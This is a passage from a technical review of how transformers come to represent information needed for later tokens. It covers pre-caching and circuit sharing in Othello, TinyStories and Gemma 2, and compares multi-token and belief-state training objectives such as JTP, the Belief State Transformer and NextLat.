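G_{\text{pre-cached}} &= \sum_{j>i} \big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big) \\
G_{\text{shared}} &= \sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

The direct part comes from the effect of $h$ on the prediction at its own position. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions, which depend on $h$ through attention. The shared part is everything else. The three add up to the full gradient because the terms subtracted in the first two lines are added back in the third.

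The shared part causes circuit sharing. For example, if tracking open brackets lowers the loss at position 40, the feature can also appear at position 12, where it may be of no use.

This split is defined relative to one hidden state, whereas Wu and colleagues sorted gradient terms by whether a loss adjusts the computation at its own position or at an earlier one. The shared part for position 12 includes any pre-caching at positions 13, 14 and so on, since that signal doesn't pass through position 12. The shared part can therefore be large even when a feature exists because of pre-caching elsewhere in the text.

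The pre-cached part also depends on the layer, and is exactly zero in the last layer because no later position reads the final hidden state. Any useless feature there must come from shared signal.

Rofin and colleagues also remove parts of the signal during training. Myopic training removes pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, they use untied training, which gives the positions before a chosen point one set of parameters and the positions after it another. The second set still reads the keys and values that the first set produces. With both restrictions, loss on the later text cannot affect the parameters used for the earlier text.

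They expect the two restrictions to harm the model in different ways. Without pre-caching, training doesn't reward a feature that never helps predict the next token at its own position, so a computation in which one attention layer prepares what a second one needs could arise only by accident. Without circuit sharing, later losses still send gradient back to earlier positions, so training can in principle find the same solution with separate weights.

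### Measuring influence by training twice

The influence measure starts from a direction $w$ that represents the feature in the finished model, whose parameters are $\theta^*$. For a model part-way through training with parameters $\theta$, the feature mismatch is

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot h_{\theta}(x) - w \cdot h_{\theta^*}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state that the model computes on text $x$. Suppose the finished model has the value 1.0 along $w$ and the current one has 0.2. The mismatch is 0.32. If the direct part of the next step raises the value to 0.3, the mismatch falls to 0.245, and the direct signal has helped to build the feature. If the pre-cached part alone would lower the value to 0.15, the mismatch would rise to about 0.36, so that signal worked against the feature in this step.

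The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes along $G$:

$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \nabla_\theta R \cdot G.$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the step brought the feature closer to its final value. For plain gradient descent with small steps, summing the influences of all three parts over the whole run and multiplying by the step size gives approximately the mismatch at the start of training.

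The procedure needs two training runs:

1. Train the model normally, freeze it, and fit linear probes to its hidden states at each layer and position. Each probe supplies one direction $w$.
2. Train again from scratch with the same initial weights, random seed and order of data, so that the second run repeats the first.
3. At every batch of the second run, compute the three gradient parts and their influence on each direction.
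4. Add up the influences over the run.

This requires more than one run because the directions are unknown until training ends, and storing every gradient until then would take an enormous amount of disk space.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The rescaling depends on the total gradient, so running Adam separately on each of the three parts of the gradient would produce steps that don't add up to the real one. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each part but apply the same rescaling to all three, so the steps add up exactly.

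The method measures progress towards one direction in one finished model, so it may barely register early learning if the network first represents the feature along another direction and then moves it. It also doesn't test whether a signal was necessary. A signal can account for little of the total movement and still be necessary, because the rest of the circuit could not have started to form without it. The training restrictions do test for necessity, so the two kinds of experiment complement each other.

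### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In both, the first ten tokens are random and the next ten follow a rule. In Majority, each of the last ten tokens is the most frequent token among the first ten, or one of the most frequent if there is a tie. The feature they looked for is "the most frequent token so far". It can't help predict the first ten tokens, which are random, but from the tenth token on it gives the answer.

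In Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens repeat whichever token most often came directly after A in the first part. In the sequence B A C B A C A B C B, for instance, C follows A twice and B follows it once, so the answer is C. A transformer can solve this with two attention layers. The first computes the feature "the preceding token is A" at every position. In the second, the position that has to answer collects the tokens at all the positions with that feature.

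The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the first token of the answer, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

One attention layer can average over the raw tokens in Majority, so that task doesn't need pre-caching. Conditioned Majority needs it because the mark a position makes in the first layer is used at a different position. The only exception is the last random token. Its position makes the first real prediction, and its own token counts towards the answer if the token before it is A, so training directly rewards the mark there. Circuit sharing could in principle spread the mark to the other nine positions, but the myopic models' accuracy suggests that this reward was too weak to build the circuit.

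Probes gave matching results. In both tasks, the feature was weakest during the random part in models with neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, and allowing either one strengthened it.

In the Majority task, the influence measure showed that the feature came mostly from shared signal during the random tokens. Direct signal took over at the tenth token, where the feature becomes useful. In Conditioned Majority, pre-cached signal built the feature in untied models, as expected, but ordinary models showed no clear pattern, although the task was designed to show pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared signal from the answer part pushed the ordinary models towards a less robust shortcut. The untied models' slightly better accuracy and stronger probes fit that suspicion, so circuit sharing may sometimes interfere with a useful circuit.

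### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc captures any line of enemy discs between it and another disc of the same player, and the captured discs change colour. A move is legal only if it captures at least one disc. Researchers train a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and then test whether it has learned to represent the board. The best-known such model, OthelloGPT, has 25 million parameters and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), predicts legal moves more than 99% of the time. Probes have found directions in its hidden states that correspond to the board, and changing the hidden states along those directions changes the moves it predicts.

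The games in the training data consist of random legal moves, so the ideal predictor gives every legal move the same probability and needs no other information about the board. Rofin and colleagues call an occupied square useful at a given moment if switching the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A useless square can become useful a few moves later.

They trained a smaller model of their own, with six layers, on 5.12 million games. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The definitions predict this trend, since pre-cached signal must vanish by the last layer. The influence measure then gave these 95% confidence intervals:

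| Signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct influence includes zero, while the pre-cached and shared intervals lie above it. The model therefore learns these squares without a reliable contribution from the next-token loss at that position. It also learns them more weakly than useful squares, since the intervals for combined influence don't overlap. The midpoints of those intervals are about 7 for useless squares and 16 for useful ones, and the direct signal accounts for nearly all the difference. Shared signal contributes about three and a half times as much as pre-cached signal to the useless squares. The same weights compute a square in every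 position, and a square that is irrelevant in one position matters in many others.

These figures come from one training run, so the intervals can't reflect variation between runs. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. They found that the results were noisy and depended on the stage of the game. Direct signal seemed to matter less relative to pre-cached signal as games went on, but they want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

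Othello models need pre-caching, even though the measured pre-cached influence is small. The myopic version's training was much less stable, it never reached the ordinary model's performance, and probes recovered the board far less well from its hidden states. One likely reason is that the shared signal at each position includes pre-caching at other positions, so myopic training removes much more than the influence shown in the table's pre-cached row.

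### The dispute over Othello world models

Researchers disagree about whether OthelloGPT has a "world model", meaning an internal picture of the board that it keeps up to date. The evidence that it does comes largely from probes, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of their accuracy requires such a picture. His baseline uses which player, if any, filled each square and when, but never changes the colour of a captured disc. It gets about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty on the released OthelloGPT reaches only 74%. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the perspective of the player to move, a linear probe reaches 99%. The model therefore computes captures and represents the board relative to that player.

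Other tests have been less favourable. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, checked whether a model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board position, and different continuations after openings that lead to different positions. A model trained on random games did well. One trained on championship games did badly, although the two had performed similarly on older tests.

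In a later experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a pretrained model on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organises games by their boards should label different boards independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.625 at telling boards apart when their legal next moves differed, but only 0.458 when the legal moves were the same. It tended to group boards that require the same next-token prediction. Models fine-tuned to output the board itself often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

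Rofin and colleagues' results could explain the evidence on both sides. Direct signal favours the squares that decide the legal moves, so two boards that differ only in other squares have similar hidden states. Pre-cached and shared signals still train the model to represent the remaining squares, so probes recover them better than chance. On this view, the model represents the board, but in less detail where the next move doesn't depend on it.

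This is a plausible account of the 2025 result, but nobody has tested the link directly. Rofin and colleagues probed one six-layer model, while the labelling experiment measured how a different, twelve-layer model generalised after fine-tuning. In the labelling study, the pretrained transformer also seems to have retained much of its information about the useless squares. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole board, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

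The account also doesn't explain the championship model. Tournament players choose good moves, so a model that predicts their games does more than list legal moves, and the squares would divide differently into useful and useless. Vafa and colleagues found a similar advantage for random training data outside Othello. Some of the disagreement about Othello therefore comes from comparing models trained on different games.

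### Syntax and story position in children's stories

For natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained very small GPT-2-style models, with four layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, on random 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Over ten seeds, ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29.

They then probed for 21 features. Ten were parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were grammatical roles, such as the subject of a sentence. The last was the token's position in the whole story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Each extract starts at a random point, so a model can't get this position by counting tokens and has to infer it from the text, for example from a phrase that typically opens or closes a story.

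Probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from myopically trained and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence of these features was significantly larger than their pre-cached influence in all four layers. Grammar often constrains the next word, so it makes sense that a model can learn these features from the next-token loss at each position alone.

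The story position feature relied more on later predictions. Pre-cached influence on it was larger than direct influence in the two middle layers. Direct influence was larger in the first layer, but only marginally larger in the last. Pre-cached influence on the feature began at one point during training, which Rofin and colleagues read as a hint that a circuit using the feature was forming. They conclude that models need pre-caching for more complex properties of a text, not for simple syntax.

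The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. It rests on a single feature, and the 21 features studied mostly don't explain the myopic models' higher loss. On average, these models give the correct next token less than half the probability that ordinary models do, yet probes still found nearly all of the features. Rofin and colleagues also describe pre-caching as necessary for coherent text, but they report prediction loss, not the quality of generated stories.

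### Why the story models lose so much more than GPT-2

The myopia gap in the story models is 0.76, more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2. One possible cause is exactly where each group stopped the gradient.

Wu and colleagues detach the earlier hidden state $h_i$, so later losses can still adjust the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Rofin and colleagues describe detaching the keys and values themselves, so the two matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself.

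If the code matches the description, this handicaps the myopic story models for a reason unrelated to pre-caching. $W_V$ learns only what a position should copy from itself, which is information it already has, and $W_K$ learns only how strongly a position should attend to itself. To find the name of a character mentioned twenty tokens ago, for example, the model has to rely on keys and values that training never adjusted for finding or carrying that information, and only the query and the later processing can adapt.

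The claim that this produces much of the 0.76 is an inference. Retraining the story models with $h_i$ detached instead would test it directly. The toy tasks are consistent with this inference. The myopic model solved Majority, which needs only an even average over earlier tokens, and failed Conditioned Majority, which needs keys that pick out particular tokens. But Conditioned Majority should also be hard under Wu and colleagues' version, so the failure can't distinguish between the two explanations. The same doubt applies to the myopic Othello model.

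Other differences could matter too. The story models were trained on at most 66 million tokens, counting repeats, while GPT-2 was trained on up to 294 million. Children's stories are also simpler and more repetitive than the GPT-2 data, so being bad at using earlier words may hurt performance more. The story models' small size is a less likely cause, because the gap shrank as models got smaller in the Pythia experiments, though that trend has its own problems.

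If syntax features still appear under this stricter restriction, where later losses can't train the keys and values, they should also appear under the milder form of myopic training.

### Which features in Gemma 2 matter later

The influence measure requires a second training run, which is impractical for a large language model. Rofin and colleagues therefore used a substitute that needs only the finished model. They applied it to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 15. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

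For each feature, they found texts that activate it strongly, set the feature to zero at the token where it peaks, and compared the model's predictions with and without the change. Let $d_j$ be the KL divergence between the two predictions for the token at position $j$. If the change happens at position $i$, the ratio

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

compares the effect on later tokens, in a window of ten, with the effect on the immediate next one. A feature with $Q = 0.01$ matters almost entirely for the next token, and one with $Q = 100$ almost entirely for tokens after that. Rofin and colleagues dropped features that had hardly any effect on any token, which left 14,565.

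The justification for $Q$ is that, close to the finished model, a signal's influence on a feature is roughly proportional to how much the matching loss rises when the feature changes. If the model's predictions are perfect, the expected rise equals the KL divergence, so $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. However, the argument uses a first-order approximation, and setting a strong feature to zero is a large change. It also assumes perfect predictions, which no real model makes.

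The values ranged from about 0.002 to over 13,000. Features such as references to scripts in web-page code had the lowest values, and a feature for the article "An" was also near the bottom, at 0.011. Features for class and method definitions in programs had the highest, and the top ten also included features for software licences and colons.

Code is common at both ends of the range of $Q$. To check this across all features, Rofin and colleagues used a language model to label whether each feature's description, written by another model, concerned a formal topic (code, mathematics, syntax or text structure). They fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of $Q$ in each group. Its standard deviation was 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 5 in $Q$ for formal features and 3.4 for the others. Formal features are thus more likely to have extreme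 values in either direction. The spread alone doesn't show that a typical code feature has a higher $Q$ than a typical feature for ordinary prose.

In a second test, adding the direction of a high-$Q$ feature to the hidden states during text generation made the model produce more code and punctuation, while low-$Q$ features had no such effect. Rofin and colleagues suggest that processing code requires keeping track of structure, such as which block a line belongs to, and that this information often becomes useful only later.

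However, a high $Q$ doesn't establish that pre-caching built the feature. The ratio leaves out shared signal, which was the largest source for useless squares in Othello. A feature could have developed because it helps predict the next token in many other texts, and then appear at this token through circuit sharing. If only later positions use it here, its $Q$ would still be high. The ratio measures when the finished model uses a feature, and only at the tokens where that feature is strongest.

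### Reading later tokens from a hidden state

Wu and colleagues had considered pre-caching as an explanation for why researchers can often predict tokens several steps ahead from a single hidden state. If pre-caching were the main explanation, features with high $Q$ should be especially useful for these predictions. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 by training a linear map on part of the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text. The map takes a layer-15 hidden state and, through the model's own frozen output layer, predicts a token a fixed number of steps ahead, up to five. They then found the directions in the hidden state that the map relies on most and measured how closely each feature lines up with them.

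The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance. The features the map used most had a relatively large effect on the immediate next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that later tokens are predictable because they depend on much the same information as the next one. For example, the topic of a sentence helps predict both the next word and the one three words later.

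This is good evidence about which features make nearby tokens easy to read off in ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about whether a model prepares for later tokens, because a linear map of this kind can miss several forms of preparation:

- Some information is useful only in combination with words that come in between. A feature for "inside a class definition" may determine how the next line of a program starts, but the token exactly three steps ahead also depends on what the program does first, and the map has no access to that.
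- Rare information has little effect on an average over mixed text. If a feature matters greatly in a small share of documents, the map gains little by using it, and the feature will not line up with the map's main directions.
- A fixed, short distance suits some predictions better than others. A closing bracket may come after five tokens or fifty.
- Later positions receive information through attention, which has its own learned matrices, and never through the output layer that the map has to use. A feature can be easy for attention to use and hard to turn into a word.

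These problems especially affect high-$Q$ features, because many of these features concern code and all of them, by definition, have most of their effect after the next token. A look-ahead map trained only on programs would deal with the rarity problem but not the others.

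## Theory: what longer-horizon objectives require of the hidden state

Next-token training often leaves a hidden state with information that only later predictions need, but the loss does not guarantee this. With several longer-horizon objectives, a model that minimises the loss perfectly must have certain information about the future in a single vector at each position. How much depends on what the extra loss predicts and on what other information is available for that prediction. In this section, $h_t$ denotes the final hidden state at position $t$.

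### Belief states

A belief state is a summary of the past that contains everything the past says about the whole future. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define it by what one can do with it. A vector is a belief state for the text $x_{1:t}$ if some randomised procedure, given only that vector, can sample the rest of the text from its true distribution $P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t})$. Teoh and colleagues use an equivalent condition. A summary $b_t$ is a belief state if, for every bounded function $f$ of the future text,

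$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T}) \mid x_{1:t}].$$

For example, $f$ could be 1 if the name Anna appears in the rest of a story and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who has only the belief state can estimate the chance that Anna appears as accurately as someone who has read the story so far.

The smallest interesting case in Hu and colleagues' paper is a language with two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. C always follows the first token, so the histories A and B give the same next-token probabilities, but the third token depends on the first. A belief state therefore has to distinguish A from B at the first position, even though predicting the next token doesn't require it.

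The full text so far is always a belief state, so the useful question is whether a fixed-size vector can be one. A belief state may also contain any amount of information beyond what is needed to predict the future, so two histories with the same distribution over futures may have different vectors.

### Why next-token training does not guarantee a belief state

Hu and colleagues prove that there is a distribution over texts, and a perfect next-token predictor for it, whose final hidden state is not a belief state. They write the predictor down for the two-text language, with hidden states of only two numbers:

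| Text so far | Hidden state | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, equally likely |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

This model has the lowest possible loss, 0.69 on the unpredictable first token and 0 afterwards. But its hidden state is the same after A as after B, so no procedure can determine from that vector alone how the text ends.

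The model still ends the text correctly because, at C, it attends to the first position, where the lower-layer hidden states record which letter came first. A recurrent network has only a fixed-size state that it updates at each token, so it would have to carry the letter along in that state. Teoh and colleagues explain that a transformer can look up past tokens whenever it needs them, so nothing pushes it to compress the past into one vector. Its hidden states together contain the information even if $h_t$ alone does not.

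The theorem shows only that such a predictor can exist. Trained models may well keep more than the minimum, as the Othello models did when they kept information about squares that did not affect the next move.

Longer-horizon objectives add a loss at position $t$ for predicting tokens beyond the next one. This loss can train the hidden state at $t$ to represent information about later tokens, so myopic training would no longer remove the incentive to do so.

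### Parallel heads: separate odds for each later token

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, predict the next $n$ tokens at once. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t}), \qquad p_i(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(f_u\big(f_{h_i}(f_s(x_{1:t}))\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_s$ is the trunk, which contains most of the network's layers, $f_{h_i}$ is a head of transformer layers for distance $i$, and $f_u$ is the output layer that all heads share. The term with $i = 1$ is the ordinary next-token loss.

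Ordinary generation uses only the next-token head. The other heads can be kept for speculative decoding, in which they draft several tokens, the model checks them all in one pass, and generation keeps those that match the next-token head's predictions.

Gloeckle and colleagues remove one trunk layer for each head they add, which keeps the number of parameters the same. Memory use is harder to limit because every head produces one score per vocabulary token at every position. They therefore run the heads one after another, add up the gradients at the trunk, and free each head's scores before starting the next.

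With two heads, the language of ACA and BCB is no longer a counterexample, because the second head has to output A after A and B after B. But each head predicts its token separately, and Hu and colleagues prove that separate predictions are not enough either. Their counterexample has four equally likely texts, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, the second token is A or B with equal probability, and so is the third. Each head therefore has the same ideal output in both cases, and a perfect model can have the same hidden state after D as after S, even though the two letters after D always match and the two after S always differ.

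Parallel heads thus require the odds of each later token, within $n$ steps, but not how those tokens depend on one another.

### What the multi-token gradient contains

The paper *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* splits the gradient of an extra head into two parts. Let $p$ be the head's probabilities for a token $k$ steps beyond the next one, and let $q$ be the model's own next-token probabilities for that same token, computed $k$ positions later with more context. Let $x$ be a vector with a 1 for the token that actually came and 0 elsewhere, and let the rows of $W$ be the output vectors. The gradient at the head's hidden state is

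$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x).$$

Suppose the head gave the actual token a probability of 0.2 and the later next-token prediction gave it 0.6. The entry for that token in $p - x$ is −0.8, the sum of −0.4 from $p - q$ and −0.4 from $q - x$. The $p - q$ term pushes the head towards the same model's prediction after it has read further. The $q - x$ term contains the next-token prediction's own error and the noise from seeing one sampled token instead of the true distribution, which remains however good the model becomes.

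The paper proposes training the trunk and heads on $p - q$ alone. For parallel heads, this shouldn't change what a perfect model has to represent. An accurate $q$, averaged over the tokens that could come in between, equals the probability of the later token given the text up to $t$, which is also the ideal output under the standard loss. The change affects how noisy the signal is during training.

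### Chained modules

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, uses a different design, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* reports that many leading models now use this sequential form. Module $k$ takes the hidden state from the module before it and the embedding of the true token $x_{t+k}$, where an embedding is the vector that the model's input table assigns to a token. A matrix $M_k$ projects the pair back to normal size, and a transformer block processes the result:

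$$\tilde h_t^{[k]} = \mathrm{TRM}_k\Big(M_k\big[\,\tilde h_t^{[k-1]};\ \mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+k})\,\big]\Big), \qquad \tilde h_t^{[0]} = h_t.$$

The main model's output layer then predicts $x_{t+k+1}$ from $\tilde h_t^{[k]}$. The training loss is the next-token loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of the modules' losses. DeepSeek-V3 predicts two tokens at each position, so it has one module.

Because each module receives the true tokens in between, the chain models how later tokens depend on earlier ones. In the doubling language, the module receives A as the second letter and must predict A after D but B after S.

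Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, object that this still doesn't require $h_t$ to hold the information. The module's transformer block has its own attention, so it can read the hidden states and tokens at all earlier positions. If the D or S came twenty tokens ago, the module can retrieve it from there, as an ordinary transformer would. The same should be true of Gloeckle and colleagues' heads, which are also transformer layers, although Hu and colleagues' theorem treats each head as reading a single vector.

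In an ordinary transformer, no later position attends to the final hidden state, so pre-caching can't shape it. The attention in DeepSeek's modules covers final hidden states at earlier positions, so losses at later positions can shape that layer through pre-caching.

The modules are unnecessary for ordinary generation, but each adds a transformer block during training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the chain also lengthens training, and that DeepSeek's test of the method's benefit did not account for the added time. In Ahn and colleagues' small-scale comparison, a transformer grew from 10.7 million parameters to 17.8 million with eight chained modules and to 16.0 million with eight parallel heads.

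### Joint prediction through a single vector

Ahn and colleagues' alternative, joint multi-token prediction (JTP), also supplies the true tokens in between but cuts off access to the rest of the past. For $D$ tokens beyond the next one, its loss per position is

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p\big(x_{t+1+i} \mid \mathrm{Fetch}(h_t,\, x_{t+1:t+i})\big).$$

Fetch is a single attention layer. Its only inputs are $h_t$ and the embeddings of a few true tokens, so any other information about the past has to come through $h_t$. Ahn and colleagues keep it small because a more powerful module could predict mostly from the true tokens, and training would then change $h_t$ little.

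A seven-bit sequence illustrates how predicting future tokens jointly differs from predicting each with a separate parallel head. The first four bits are random. The last three repeat the first three if the fourth is 1 and flip them if it is 0. After 011, the remaining four bits are either 1011 or 0100. Whatever the first three bits are, each of the remaining four is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model with parallel heads can have the same hidden state after all eight possible beginnings. To predict the four bits jointly from $h_t$, a model needs $h_t$ to encode all of the first three.

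Ahn and colleagues call the result a short-horizon belief state. Teoh and colleagues later showed when it is a full belief state. They call a source of text $k$-observable if any two histories that give the same joint distribution over the next $k$ tokens also give the same distribution over the entire future. For such a source, a perfect JTP model whose window covers $k$ tokens has a full belief state at every position.

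The language of ACA and BCB is 2-observable, so a two-token window is enough. If fifty Cs separated the two matching letters, the window would have to cover 51 tokens. Teoh and colleagues consider the condition impractical for long documents, where a detail may not matter until thousands of tokens later.

Ahn and colleagues put the total computation on the order of $T^2L + TD^2$ for a text of $T$ tokens, a model of $L$ layers and a window of $D$ tokens. The extra $TD^2$ term is small when $D$ is well below $\sqrt{TL}$, which is about 300 for 4,096 tokens and 22 layers, ignoring constant factors. The module's size does not depend on $D$. Part of the module stays in the finished model, because next-token predictions also pass through one of its matrices.

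### The Belief State Transformer

Hu and colleagues' own design gives the full guarantee with no limit on distance. It uses two encoders. A forward encoder turns the text so far into a vector $F_t = F(x_{1:t})$, and a backward encoder reads from the end of the text and turns a later passage into $B_{t+k} = B(x_{t+k:T})$. From these two vectors alone, small output networks predict the token right after the first passage and the token right before the second:

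$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BST}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log T_n(x_{t+1} \mid F_t, B_{t+k}) - \log T_p(x_{t+k-1} \mid F_t, B_{t+k})\Big].$$

The average runs over all pairs of a beginning and an ending, including the empty ending.

Hu and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, $F_t$ is a belief state. The proof factors the probability of the rest of the text from back to front:

$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = P(x_T \mid x_{1:t})\; P(x_{T-1} \mid x_{1:t}, x_T) \cdots P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, x_{t+2:T}).$$

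Each factor is $T_p$'s prediction of the token before some ending, given $F_t$ and the encoding of that ending. One can therefore start with $F_t$ and the empty ending, sample the last token, encode it, sample the token before it, and continue until the rest of the text is complete. The past affects the samples only through $F_t$. In the doubling language, if the last letter is A, the letter before it must be A after D and B after S, so $F_t$ must differ between the two cases.

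Generation needs only the forward encoder and a stored vector for the empty ending, unless the user wants to steer the text towards a given ending. Training takes much more computation, because a 256-token story has over 32,000 pairs of beginning and ending. Hu and colleagues encode each passage only once and add up the gradients from all pairs before passing them back through the encoders. Even so, on the TinyStories collection their original version completed 0.2 training steps per second, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary transformer, and its next-token loss was worse (1.013 against 0.929).

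A revised version shares one set of parameters between the two encoders, trains on 2% of the pairs and gives 90% of the weight to plain next-token prediction. It ran at 0.8 steps per second and matched the ordinary model's next-token loss.

### Next-latent prediction: a state that can be updated

Teoh and colleagues' next-latent prediction (NextLat) reaches the same guarantee by looking one step ahead. Alongside the transformer they train a small network, the dynamics model $p_\psi$, which receives $h_t$ and the next token and predicts $h_{t+1}$. For an ordinary transformer, which computes its hidden states without randomness, their theorem has two conditions:

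$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1}) = h_{t+1}.$$

If both hold at every position, $h_t$ is a belief state.

In the two-text language, for example, the hidden states after A and B must differ even before C arrives. If they were the same, the dynamics model would receive identical inputs when C arrived and give identical outputs. But the true hidden states after AC and BC must differ, because the next token is A in one case and B in the other, so the update condition would fail. By the same reasoning, the hidden states after D and S must differ, because an A after D must be followed by another A, and an A after S must be followed by a B.

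The general proof works backwards from the end of the text. The hidden state before the last token is a belief state because it gives the correct probabilities for that token, and nothing comes after it. Now suppose $h_{t+1}$ is a belief state. Starting from $h_t$, one can sample $x_{t+1}$ with the output layer, compute $h_{t+1}$ with the dynamics model, and sample the remaining tokens from $h_{t+1}$. So $h_t$ is also a belief state, and the same argument applies to each earlier position. Predicting one step ahead is therefore enough for any horizon, without a condition like $k$-observability.

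In practice, Teoh and colleagues train with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NextLat}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \lambda_h\, \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}],\, \hat h_{t+i}\big) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}]) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big),$$

averaged over positions. The dynamics model produces $\hat h_{t+i}$ by updating its own prediction $i$ times with the true tokens. SmoothL1 is a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones, and sg marks a detached target. The KL term compares the next-token probabilities that follow from the true and the predicted hidden states, with the output layer frozen. The theorem needs only $d = 1$ and no KL term; the rest strengthens the signal.

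If the target were not detached, the network could lower the error by making its hidden states easier to predict instead of more informative. The next-token loss already prevents the extreme case of identical hidden states, but Teoh and colleagues got better results with the target detached.

In one respect, NextLat's requirement is stronger than requiring a belief state. $h_t$ and the new token must be enough to predict any information about the past in $h_{t+1}$, even if it has no bearing on the future. If circuit sharing causes $h_{t+1}$ to represent an irrelevant Othello square, the loss pushes $h_t$ to represent that square as well.

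The dynamics model in these experiments is a three-layer feed-forward network. Generation doesn't require it, but it can draft tokens for speculative decoding. Teoh and colleagues expect larger language models to need a stronger dynamics model, but they warn against letting it attend to the whole history, because that would remove the pressure to compress the history. They propose treating the last $w$ hidden states together as the belief state and using DeepSeek's module with attention limited to that window. The two methods would then share nearly all their components, and whether the theorem applies would depend on the length of the attention window.

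### Summaries of the future

Mahajan and colleagues' future summary prediction replaces the many heads with one, which receives the text up to $t$ and predicts a vector $a$ that summarises the text from $x_{t+2}$ onwards. They use two kinds of summary.

- The bag-of-words version has one entry per vocabulary token, equal to 1 if that token occurs anywhere in the coming window and 0 if not. The loss scores each entry as a yes-or-no prediction, with weights that can favour more distinctive words.
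- The learned version takes its target from a second language model, which reads text from right to left. Its hidden state after reading everything from $x_{t+2}$ to the end is the summary, and the loss is the squared distance to it.

To support a perfect bag-of-words head, the hidden state has to encode the probability that each token will occur in the window, but not the tokens' order or combinations. The requirements are harder to characterise when the head predicts a learned summary of the future. Under a squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target over all possible futures, so the hidden state has to encode that average but not the full range of futures. The target may also omit information about the future. Mahajan and colleagues take it from a right-to-left model trained to predict $x_{t+1}$ from the text after it, so the target keeps the parts of the future that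 bear on the next token. This model is itself a one-step predictor, so Hu and colleagues' counterexample applies to it in reverse. In the language of ACA and BCB, it predicts C whether the last letter is A or B, so its hidden state may be the same for both.

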